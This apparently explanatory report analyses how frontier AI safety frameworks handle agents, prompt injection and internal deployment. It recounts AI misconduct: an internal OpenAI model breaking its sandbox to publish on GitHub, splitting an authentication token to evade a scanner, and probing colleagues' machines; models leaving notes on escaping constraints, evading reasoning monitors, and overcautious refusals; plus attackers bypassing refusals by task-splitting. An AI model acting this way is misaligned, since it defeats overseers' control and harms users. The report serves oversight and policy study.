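Safety margins can allow for some of these gaps, but nobody knows how large they should be. Anthropic called estimating future improvements "very difficult", and the ARC results show how much a change in memory alone can improve performance on some tasks. But a margin only has to last until the next test, so a company that retests more often can use a smaller one.

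Retest triggers work best for changes the developer makes itself, because it knows when it has, for example, given the model a browser. Testing on a regular schedule can also cover what customers have built, if the testers find out about it. But a schedule suits gradual progress, and a new harness can produce a large jump in capability in a day.

It is probably best to put the burden of proof on the developer. Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT agent. A developer can then add safeguards without first finding the exact tool that would make a model dangerous.

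Precaution can also make a system less helpful, though. Expert testers flagged 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed too cautious in harmless conversations about biology. Precaution also depends on having suitable safeguards ready, as OpenAI did for the High level. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI had instead committed to halt further development until it had specified them.

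## Agents that act for users

A user might ask an agent to book a trip or fix a bug in a program. The term "agentic risk" covers three dangers that need different safeguards, though people often speak of it as a single thing.

A person can misuse an agent, for instance by using it to break into a company's network. The agent is doing what its user wants, so the developer has to stop the user.

A third party can hijack an agent by planting instructions in text the agent reads, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her email, and one message contains the line "forward all invoices to this address". The model receives her request and the message as one stream of text, so it may mistake the message for an instruction.

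An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody is attacking it. Willison (2026) describes a harmless case in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar and suggested that it look at the software his program depended on. When he came back a few minutes later, it was still working on the scrollbar, but it was opening browser windows on his computer, which he had not told it to do.

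The frameworks cover these dangers unevenly, and only when the possible harm is very large. OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's from 2023, addresses catastrophes such as thousands of deaths, so neither covers stolen emails or a deleted database, whoever is at fault.

| Danger | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, 2.0 (2025) | Anthropic, 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person misuses the agent | Covered for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks | Covered for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI research | Covered for chemical and biological weapons; no separate threshold for cyberattacks |
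| A third party hijacks the agent | No category of its own | No threshold of its own | No threshold of its own |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | Safeguards for large-scale internal use if the model has High cyber capability; otherwise unclear | Covered if the model could undermine human control | Covered if sabotage by the model could make a global catastrophe much more likely |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

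In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state.

Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers got around Claude's refusal training by splitting the job into small, innocent-looking tasks and by posing as a security firm testing a client's defenses. The agent sometimes hindered them by reporting login details that did not work.

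These figures come from the company that supplied the agent, and a share of the work is a rough measure. People still chose the targets and built the system that directed the agent, which may have been the hardest part. But the case is good evidence that an agent can do much of the work of an attack. We can learn little from it about hijacking or about agents that exceed their instructions, because this agent broadly did what its users told it to.

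The campaign also showed that thresholds for cyberattacks are hard to write. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Seven months before Anthropic's disclosure, a critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* warned that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automated anything completely. The campaign, in which people were involved at a handful of decision points, was close to the case the critique described.

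One of the cyber thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) depends on cost instead. A model reaches it if it makes high-impact attacks at least about ten times cheaper. If people did 10 to 20% of the work in the 2025 campaign, and the rest would otherwise have needed human labor, the agent cut the labor five- to tenfold. The cost of running the agent and checking its false reports would reduce the saving. Still, a model can reach this kind of threshold when attacks are only partly automated, so it seems the better design.

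Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts and notified the victims. These safeguards of a hosted chat product also worked on an agent, but only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets.

### Hijacking through text

Prompt injection fits poorly into the usual division between malicious users and misaligned models. OpenAI considers separate safeguards for "a malicious user" and "a misaligned model", which it calls two of the main ways harm can occur. For malicious users, a developer can argue that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitors catch people before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access.

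Vetting and banning customers doesn't help when a trustworthy customer's agent opens a hostile web page, because the attacker doesn't need an account. Training the model to refuse harmful requests may not help much either, since the attacker can ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an invoice. The developer has to train the model to ignore instructions from unauthorized sources or limit what the agent can do after it reads untrusted content. OpenAI partly took the second approach when it launched ChatGPT agent without memory.

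Developers report progress in training models to resist prompt injection. OpenAI's September 2026 system card describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. This is encouraging, but customers can't tell from a comparison with an older model how many attacks still succeed. Small failure rates matter because an attacker can reuse the same text. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, a message shown to 100,000 agents would hijack about a hundred of them.

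Anthropic keeps its prompt-injection tests separate from its RSP evaluations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, goes chapter by chapter through the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In that card, the injection results appear under agentic safety, and the RSP evaluations have their own chapter.

This separation is reasonable for most products, because a hijacked shopping agent will not cause a catastrophe. It is harder to defend for an agent that can access a power company's controls or an AI developer's training code. Version 3.4 of the RSP could be read broadly enough to cover such an agent. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out catastrophic sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", and an outsider can direct a system through hidden instructions. The safeguards Anthropic suggests for that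 threshold include restricting and monitoring what models do inside the company, which would also limit the damage from a hijacked agent.

### How the autonomy thresholds changed

The first frameworks addressed the danger of an agent acting on its own by setting thresholds for autonomy. Anthropic's original threshold, for autonomous replication, triggered the full ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 of its framework, in October 2024, turned that threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but reaching it would no longer automatically require the ASL-3 safeguards.

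Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the level of autonomy it had first considered "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". In the same version, it added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when version 2 of its framework split the 2023 version's Model Autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means that OpenAI tests for it at every covered deployment and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a threshold. The other two became Research Categories, which OpenAI only commits to studying further. The first is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The second is autonomous replication and adaptation,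 which for OpenAI includes the ability to resist shutdown.

To become a Tracked Category, a capability has to create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought self-improvement needed different tests and created a distinct risk that AI would accelerate in ways that are hard to track. It considered the threat models for the other two capabilities "not yet sufficiently mature", though those capabilities might qualify later.

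Despite its critical tone, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new treatment of misaligned models in internal use as much better than the old framework's single sentence on misalignment. It objects that only High cyber capability clearly triggered the safeguards. OpenAI listed a misalignment report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy if the model was also High or Critical in a Tracked Category. But it was unclear whether OpenAI would measure long-range autonomy, and it promised to publish test results only for Tracked Categories, so the public might never learn about a model's long-range autonomy, the capability most relevant to an agent.

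The critic also doubted the kinds of evidence OpenAI would accept. A developer could argue, for example, that a model had shown few signs of deception in tests. But a model trying to avoid detection might misbehave so rarely that it never did so during testing. OpenAI also suggested arguing that a model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm. Both arguments get weaker as a company sells agents that work longer and connect to more of the customer's systems.

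Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its safety framework in February 2025 to cover "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control (*Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025).

Google DeepMind's framework set two levels of "instrumental reasoning", based on how well a model understands its own situation and how well it can evade oversight. A model reaches the first level when the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control if unmonitored. The response is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning in high-stakes deployments. A red team tests whether the monitor would catch a model actively trying to get around it. A model reaches the second level when monitoring is no longer enough, and Google DeepMind had no safeguard for that level yet. By version 3.1, reaching a misalignment threshold also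 triggered the requirement for advance approval of high-risk internal use.

Monitoring written reasoning may not stay reliable for long. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had noted that its findings on the earlier model came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor. Those findings are therefore better evidence of what the model can do when asked than of what it tends to do.

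### Badly drawn or dropped in time?

So two of the three companies relaxed their rules on autonomy just as agents were becoming products. OpenAI cited "increasingly agentic" systems as a reason for updating its framework, and referred readers to the system card for Operator, an agent it had already built to use a web browser. Three months later it launched ChatGPT agent, which it rated High for biology but did not rate for autonomy, because that category no longer existed.

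There is a good case that the early thresholds were badly drawn. Customers want agents that can work without supervision, and that ability is dangerous only when combined with something else, such as hacking skill, access to important systems or an unintended goal. A threshold for autonomy alone would eventually have applied to every useful agent, including those that do only routine paperwork.

The safeguards Anthropic attached to its threshold were also an odd match for the risk. Better security might make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company, but red-teaming for dangerous information would not.

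The companies removed some rules but also added others. OpenAI's 2025 framework extended testing to some internal agents, and its safeguards against misaligned models were largely new. Autonomy no longer had its own threshold, but it became a factor in other rules.

A skeptic can reply that a temporary threshold is useful because it holds until the company has something better. Anthropic's original promise to pause until its safeguards were ready means little if the company can lower the requirements as its models approach the next level. If OpenAI's threat models for autonomy were too immature for a threshold in 2025, they were presumably no more mature in 2023, when the company graded autonomy from low to critical.

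Anthropic's later revisions give the skeptic some support. Since February 2026, its policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument about competition may be right, but it has no bearing on whether a threshold was well drawn.

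Neither company's change log includes a test result showing that a model was close to a threshold when the company dropped it. Such a result would be the best evidence that the company dropped the threshold to avoid being restricted by it. The public evidence better supports the explanation that the original thresholds were badly drawn, particularly Anthropic's, which the company explicitly said it had set too low.

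It is a weaker defense of what OpenAI put in their place. OpenAI listed promotion to a Tracked Category as the "potential response" for autonomous replication, but gave no date and no test result that would trigger it. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models and the three intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes made it difficult to treat long-range autonomy as only a research subject. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the time OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework, it had new monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs.

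Anthropic has since brought autonomy back in a different form. The sabotage threshold in version 3.4 applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. This combination describes the danger better than the ability to self-copy does. But Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first for models used within AI companies and later for governments, so an ordinary customer's agent will rarely come close to meeting it.

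### Rules outside the frameworks

Most of the rules that affect an ordinary user's agent are outside the safety frameworks, and some are product settings. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user for permission before a purchase, to require supervision for tasks such as sending email, and to refuse bank transfers. Asking for confirmation protects against an agent that has been hijacked or takes too much initiative, but only if the user reads the request.

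Other rules are in usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with a model, and in documents on how the model itself should behave. OpenAI's behaviour document is the Model Spec. The company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to human intent, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI conceded that its current models did not yet fully follow the new text.

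*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, lists the three sources of risk in the updated spec: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Safety frameworks cover these three dangers unevenly. Thezvi would have liked to keep the older distinction between a model that has the wrong goal and one that makes a mistake in pursuing the right one. That distinction matters for agents because closer supervision may be enough for an agent that makes mistakes but not for one that is hiding something.

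System cards contain most of the tests. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI said in December 2026 that its fixed tests check whether agents bypass restrictions, act without permission, exceed the rights they were given or conceal obstacles. The company also monitors models in real use and has other AI agents search for violations, since a model may recognize a familiar test and adjust its behavior.

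Newer models have done much better in developers' tests. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

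Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, so some of the improvement in its behavior may not carry over to real work. Anthropic says this makes the model harder to predict.

A result like this has no fixed consequence under version 3.4 of the RSP, which sets no rate of sandbox escapes above which Anthropic must hold back a model. Anthropic weighs such evidence in its overall judgment of misalignment risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in 2026 because of the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released the models, as its policy allowed.

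A rule outside the framework is also easier to change. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the RSP and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. Staff can anonymously report suspected violations, and roughly once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures. A product team can remove a confirmation step without any of these checks unless another rule applies. At OpenAI, removing the step could reopen a safety assessment, but only if the change was significant and the assessment had relied on that step.

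The Model Spec falls in between, because OpenAI publishes it with a change log, so readers can at least find changes and argue about them. In the October update, OpenAI moved the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects from the highest level of authority to one that a user can explicitly override. This rule directly addresses agents that do more than they should. thezvi was sorry to see the change, although according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

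Many of these rules have good reasons to stay separate from the safety framework. Anthropic wants the RSP to stay focused on catastrophic risks, and a board should not have to vote on which purchases a user must confirm. A framework could still require some tested protection against hijacking and overreach for agents with certain kinds of access, and leave the details to the product team. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports could support such a requirement, because the company already commits to keep its practice in line with the safeguards it describes there or to report noteworthy departures.

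On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, together with six reports from the previous six months. The scheme is separate from the Preparedness Framework. It gives outsiders information about long-range autonomy that the 2025 framework did not promise, but a report does not by itself require OpenAI to withdraw an agent or limit the agent's access.

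## Use of unreleased models inside the company

A developer's own staff are usually the first people to use a new model for real work. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. Two months later the public still had no access to the model, but OpenAI had already temporarily withdrawn it from its own staff, partly because it had got around the limits of its sandbox. A safety rule that takes effect at public launch would not have applied to the model during this period.

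Staff often work with fewer restrictions than customers do. People who test for dangerous capabilities, for instance, may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of the public product. Internal models can also have access to the company's code and infrastructure. A coding agent that the training team uses can change how the company trains its next model, which a customer's chat assistant can't do. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

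There are reasons to treat internal use more leniently than use by customers. The company knows who its users are, can read their logs, and can switch the model off without breaking a customer's product. Limited internal use is also a good way to find problems that tests missed. But the main dangers inside a company differ from those that customers pose.

### Sabotage, insiders and theft

People in the industry seem to worry most about sabotage. A model that writes research code could alter a few numbers, hide unwelcome results or steer researchers towards dead ends. It might do this because it has goals its developer never intended, or because it is trying too hard to finish a task and treats oversight as an obstacle. Sabotage would be difficult to catch, since experiments often fail for ordinary reasons. If the model also helps to train or monitor its successor, its flaws could carry over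 to a more capable model.

There is some early evidence of behavior like this. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. The notes don't show that any later model acted on them.

An employee could also misuse a model. A helpful-only version would not refuse requests for help with a cyberattack or with handing the weights to a foreign government. Identity checks are of little use here, because the company has already checked and hired the employee.

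Outsiders might steal the model too. An unreleased model is probably worth more to a thief than the public one, and a stolen helpful-only version would follow the thief's instructions without further training. In the most extreme scenario, the model itself copies its weights to a server that the company doesn't control.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was an early study devoted to internal deployment. It describes two main dangers. A company might automate its research with a misaligned system and lose control of it before anyone outside notices, or a small group inside the company might use AI far more advanced than anyone else's to gain unchecked power. Apollo recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, decide which people and systems may use a model and for what, and share key information with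 governments. The clauses companies have since added deal mainly with loss of control, and much less with a small group seizing power.

### The clauses on internal use

Anthropic acted first, with the access controls and monitoring in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. It published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards alongside the policy. Staff would have different levels of clearance, and researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights as bait for thieves.

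In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

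Anthropic may simply have been honest in making this change, because it is very hard to stop a skilled engineer who works with the weights every day from stealing them. But such engineers are among the people with the most access to unreleased models, and Anthropic stopped promising to protect the weights from them just before the standard first applied. The exclusion applied only to theft, so the rules on access and monitoring still covered an insider who misused a model.

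Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale". It gives examples of demanding ways to test the safeguards, but doesn't promise to use any particular one. Red-teamers can train a deliberately hostile agent and measure how often the monitors catch it. In "canary evaluations", the model tries to break through simplified versions of the company's security controls, so that success gives a warning before the real controls are in danger.

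Google DeepMind had previously reviewed safety cases only before external launches. In September 2025, version 3.0 of its framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that had reached its thresholds for machine-learning research. OpenAI had tied its clause on internal use to a model's hacking ability instead.

Anthropic took another approach in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety framework introduced Risk Reports. These must also cover an unreleased model if its internal use could add significantly to the risk from released models. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish a separate, "off-cycle" analysis. This is better than waiting for a launch, but Anthropic itself judges which internal models are risky enough to count. The rule also mostly requires the company to explain the risk, and staff can use the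 model while the analysis is being written.

Anthropic revised the arrangement twice in the following three months. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 refined the approach to off-cycle updates.

### A gap in OpenAI's table

OpenAI's framework sets out its thresholds, risks and safeguards in a table. Among the safeguards for internal use, those against misalignment oddly appear only beside High cyber capability. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, but OpenAI requires only security controls for that model.

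If a model were excellent at research engineering but mediocre at hacking, OpenAI could let it write much of the code for its successor without first showing that the model is aligned or that monitors would catch it misbehaving. This is close to the situation where sabotage would matter most.

The link to hacking reflects OpenAI's concern that a model might bypass the sandboxes and monitors that constrain it, which would undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. A model that is bad at hacking would struggle to bypass these safeguards. But a model with permission to edit the training code can sabotage it without breaking into anything.

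The gap may be fairly small in practice, because models that are good at engineering also tend to be good at finding software flaws. If so, the cyber clause will usually apply in time. It still seems unwise to rely on that overlap when OpenAI could have closed the gap by repeating one line of the table.

Biology has a similar gap, since only the security controls apply until outsiders get access to a model. Under these controls, staff get only the access their jobs require, the company logs and reviews that access, and some models may need extra approvals. This limits who can use a model, but does much less to limit what an authorised employee asks it to do.

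### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The cyber clause had its first public test in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had never done at a launch before. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had not met it. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. It read the clause as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

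Both sides can cite the same row of the table. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment without any condition about autonomy, which supports the watchdog. But the risk column describes how models could get past the company's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI could argue that the safeguards are meant to address this risk, which doesn't arise without autonomy.

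The watchdog's reading seems better, because the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore have made its argument about GPT-5.3-Codex in a Safeguards Report, with test results, for its Safety Advisory Group to assess. If a lack of autonomy meant that the requirement never applied, there would be little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement.

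OpenAI's position also had a practical weakness, because it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, which was still only a research category. OpenAI relied instead on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. That is a weak basis for leaving out a safeguard, even if it may have been a reasonable basis for a belief about the model. It is especially weak because OpenAI had rated the model High out of uncertainty.

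The dispute was about more than drafting, because California by then required large developers to follow the frameworks they published.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Five days after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic faced a similar question about a threshold and answered it differently. Once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

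Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. For this reason, when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the external version of its Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026.

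This is a good way to handle an uncertain threshold. The company does the work that the threshold would require without having to settle whether the model has crossed it. This mostly takes staff time. But Anthropic had made this promise at a product launch, outside the policy, so it could have dropped it more easily than a clause in the policy.

METR had reviewed an earlier pilot report, on Claude Opus 4, in 2025. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. Outside review is useful because a sabotage report consists largely of judgments, such as whether a model could hide its aims during testing, though the reviewer has to rely on what the company shares.

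METR has also tried a company review designed to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is coming. This suits internal use much better than a review before launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The developers could decide which non-public information METR disclosed, so readers of the public report have less information than METR had.

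### The long-running model

OpenAI's report on the model that disproved the geometry conjecture is the most detailed public account of internal use going wrong. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that brought a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one, and submitted its work. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

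The conflicting instructions make the choice of GitHub somewhat understandable, but they don't excuse breaking through the sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries used the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leaked method was a harmless training trick, but OpenAI could not have taken back something more dangerous either.

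In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. It said, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that checks one action at a time might not flag any of these steps.

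OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because it had found that its models did this less well in long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines the model's work as a whole and can pause a session. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue, so this step depends on the judgment of an employee who probably wants the job finished.

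To check the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, which it had no good reason to do. A company might consider this more serious if a human employee did it. The replays were also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards to address these failures.

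OpenAI restored limited access and said it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The pause counts in the company's favor, particularly because it slowed OpenAI's own research. But OpenAI doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework in its account. According to Transformer, no law required the company to act, and it disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but it is unclear whether limited use by staff would count as one.

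### Assessors inside the building

Outsiders have mostly tested models through the same kind of interface customers use, which reveals little about how a developer supervises its own agents. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same, with "employee-like access".

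*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessors examine at least how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned. It calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. The terms, many of which thezvi quotes, differ a good deal between assessors.

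| Assessor | Subject | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, including during internal use | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, which it studies by analysing the inner workings of models | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment still depends on agreeing its scope |
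| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses internal use most explicitly. Apollo will investigate whether models have tried, during use by OpenAI's staff, to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

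Information from employees is harder to use because Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Under these conditions, an employee with a serious concern about the company may well keep quiet.

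Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

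Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some vetting seems fair, since assessors will handle very sensitive material. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace, and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused.

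The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling, because the public has hardly any other way to find out about a model that only staff can use. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

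Time may be just as serious a constraint. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had a total of six days on site. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered much worse than a human's. The new assessors have more time, but they may have far more to read.

Three safety researchers who had been closely involved with that investigation, and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, argued that the new terms let the company easily hide whatever information it wants. They are in a dispute with the company, but they also know better than most outsiders where it keeps such information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised.

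thezvi welcomes the program as a start and considers the four assessors good choices. His most important objection is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor with that task could have examined the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy and reported whether OpenAI had kept to its framework. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include how test results affect decisions to release a model.

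## Thresholds for automated AI research

Developers have written separate thresholds for using models internally to build better models. Most capability thresholds describe a harmful act, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a power company. A model that speeds up AI research may do nothing harmful itself, but new models with new abilities could then arrive faster than the company can test, secure or learn to supervise them.

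OpenAI gave this as its reason for separating self-improvement from its old autonomy category. Anthropic adds that fast AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers in its policy. It also warns that models might by then do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, so a deceptive model could tamper with the evidence about itself.

A threshold for AI research is therefore partly a threshold for speed, which is hard to measure. A company can question a finished model about viruses, but to find out whether the model has sped up research, the company has to track its own progress for months and estimate how fast it would have gone without the model.

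### The definitions

Anthropic's first threshold for AI research, set in October 2024, covered models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its policy split this threshold into two levels. The lower level covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher level covered models that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The policy's summary of its thresholds gave no number for this acceleration.

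Anthropic also set a preliminary test that took fewer resources to run. If a model could not yet complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would treat both levels as ruled out.

The third version of the policy, from 2026, has no entry-level threshold. Its threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times what they cost, or if Anthropic sees or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI. In principle the threshold also covers automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

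OpenAI's High level, a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher, is much lower than this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 critique, considers it low enough because weaker models "aren't scary in this category". The Critical level is full automation of AI research. One sign of it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), with OpenAI keeping up this pace for several months.

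A model reaches Google DeepMind's lower level if the company has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The company gives no number for how much faster. A model reaches the higher level if it can fully automate the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. "Any team" presumably means every such team, though it could mean just one.

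In April 2026, Google DeepMind merged these levels with its misalignment thresholds. A GovAI staff member's analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), suggests that the two risks have similar causes and need similar safeguards. This makes sense because a misaligned model could do the most damage while building its successor. The merged section also has an earlier level for models good enough at evading basic oversight. The analyst finds this level's definition vague and can't tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

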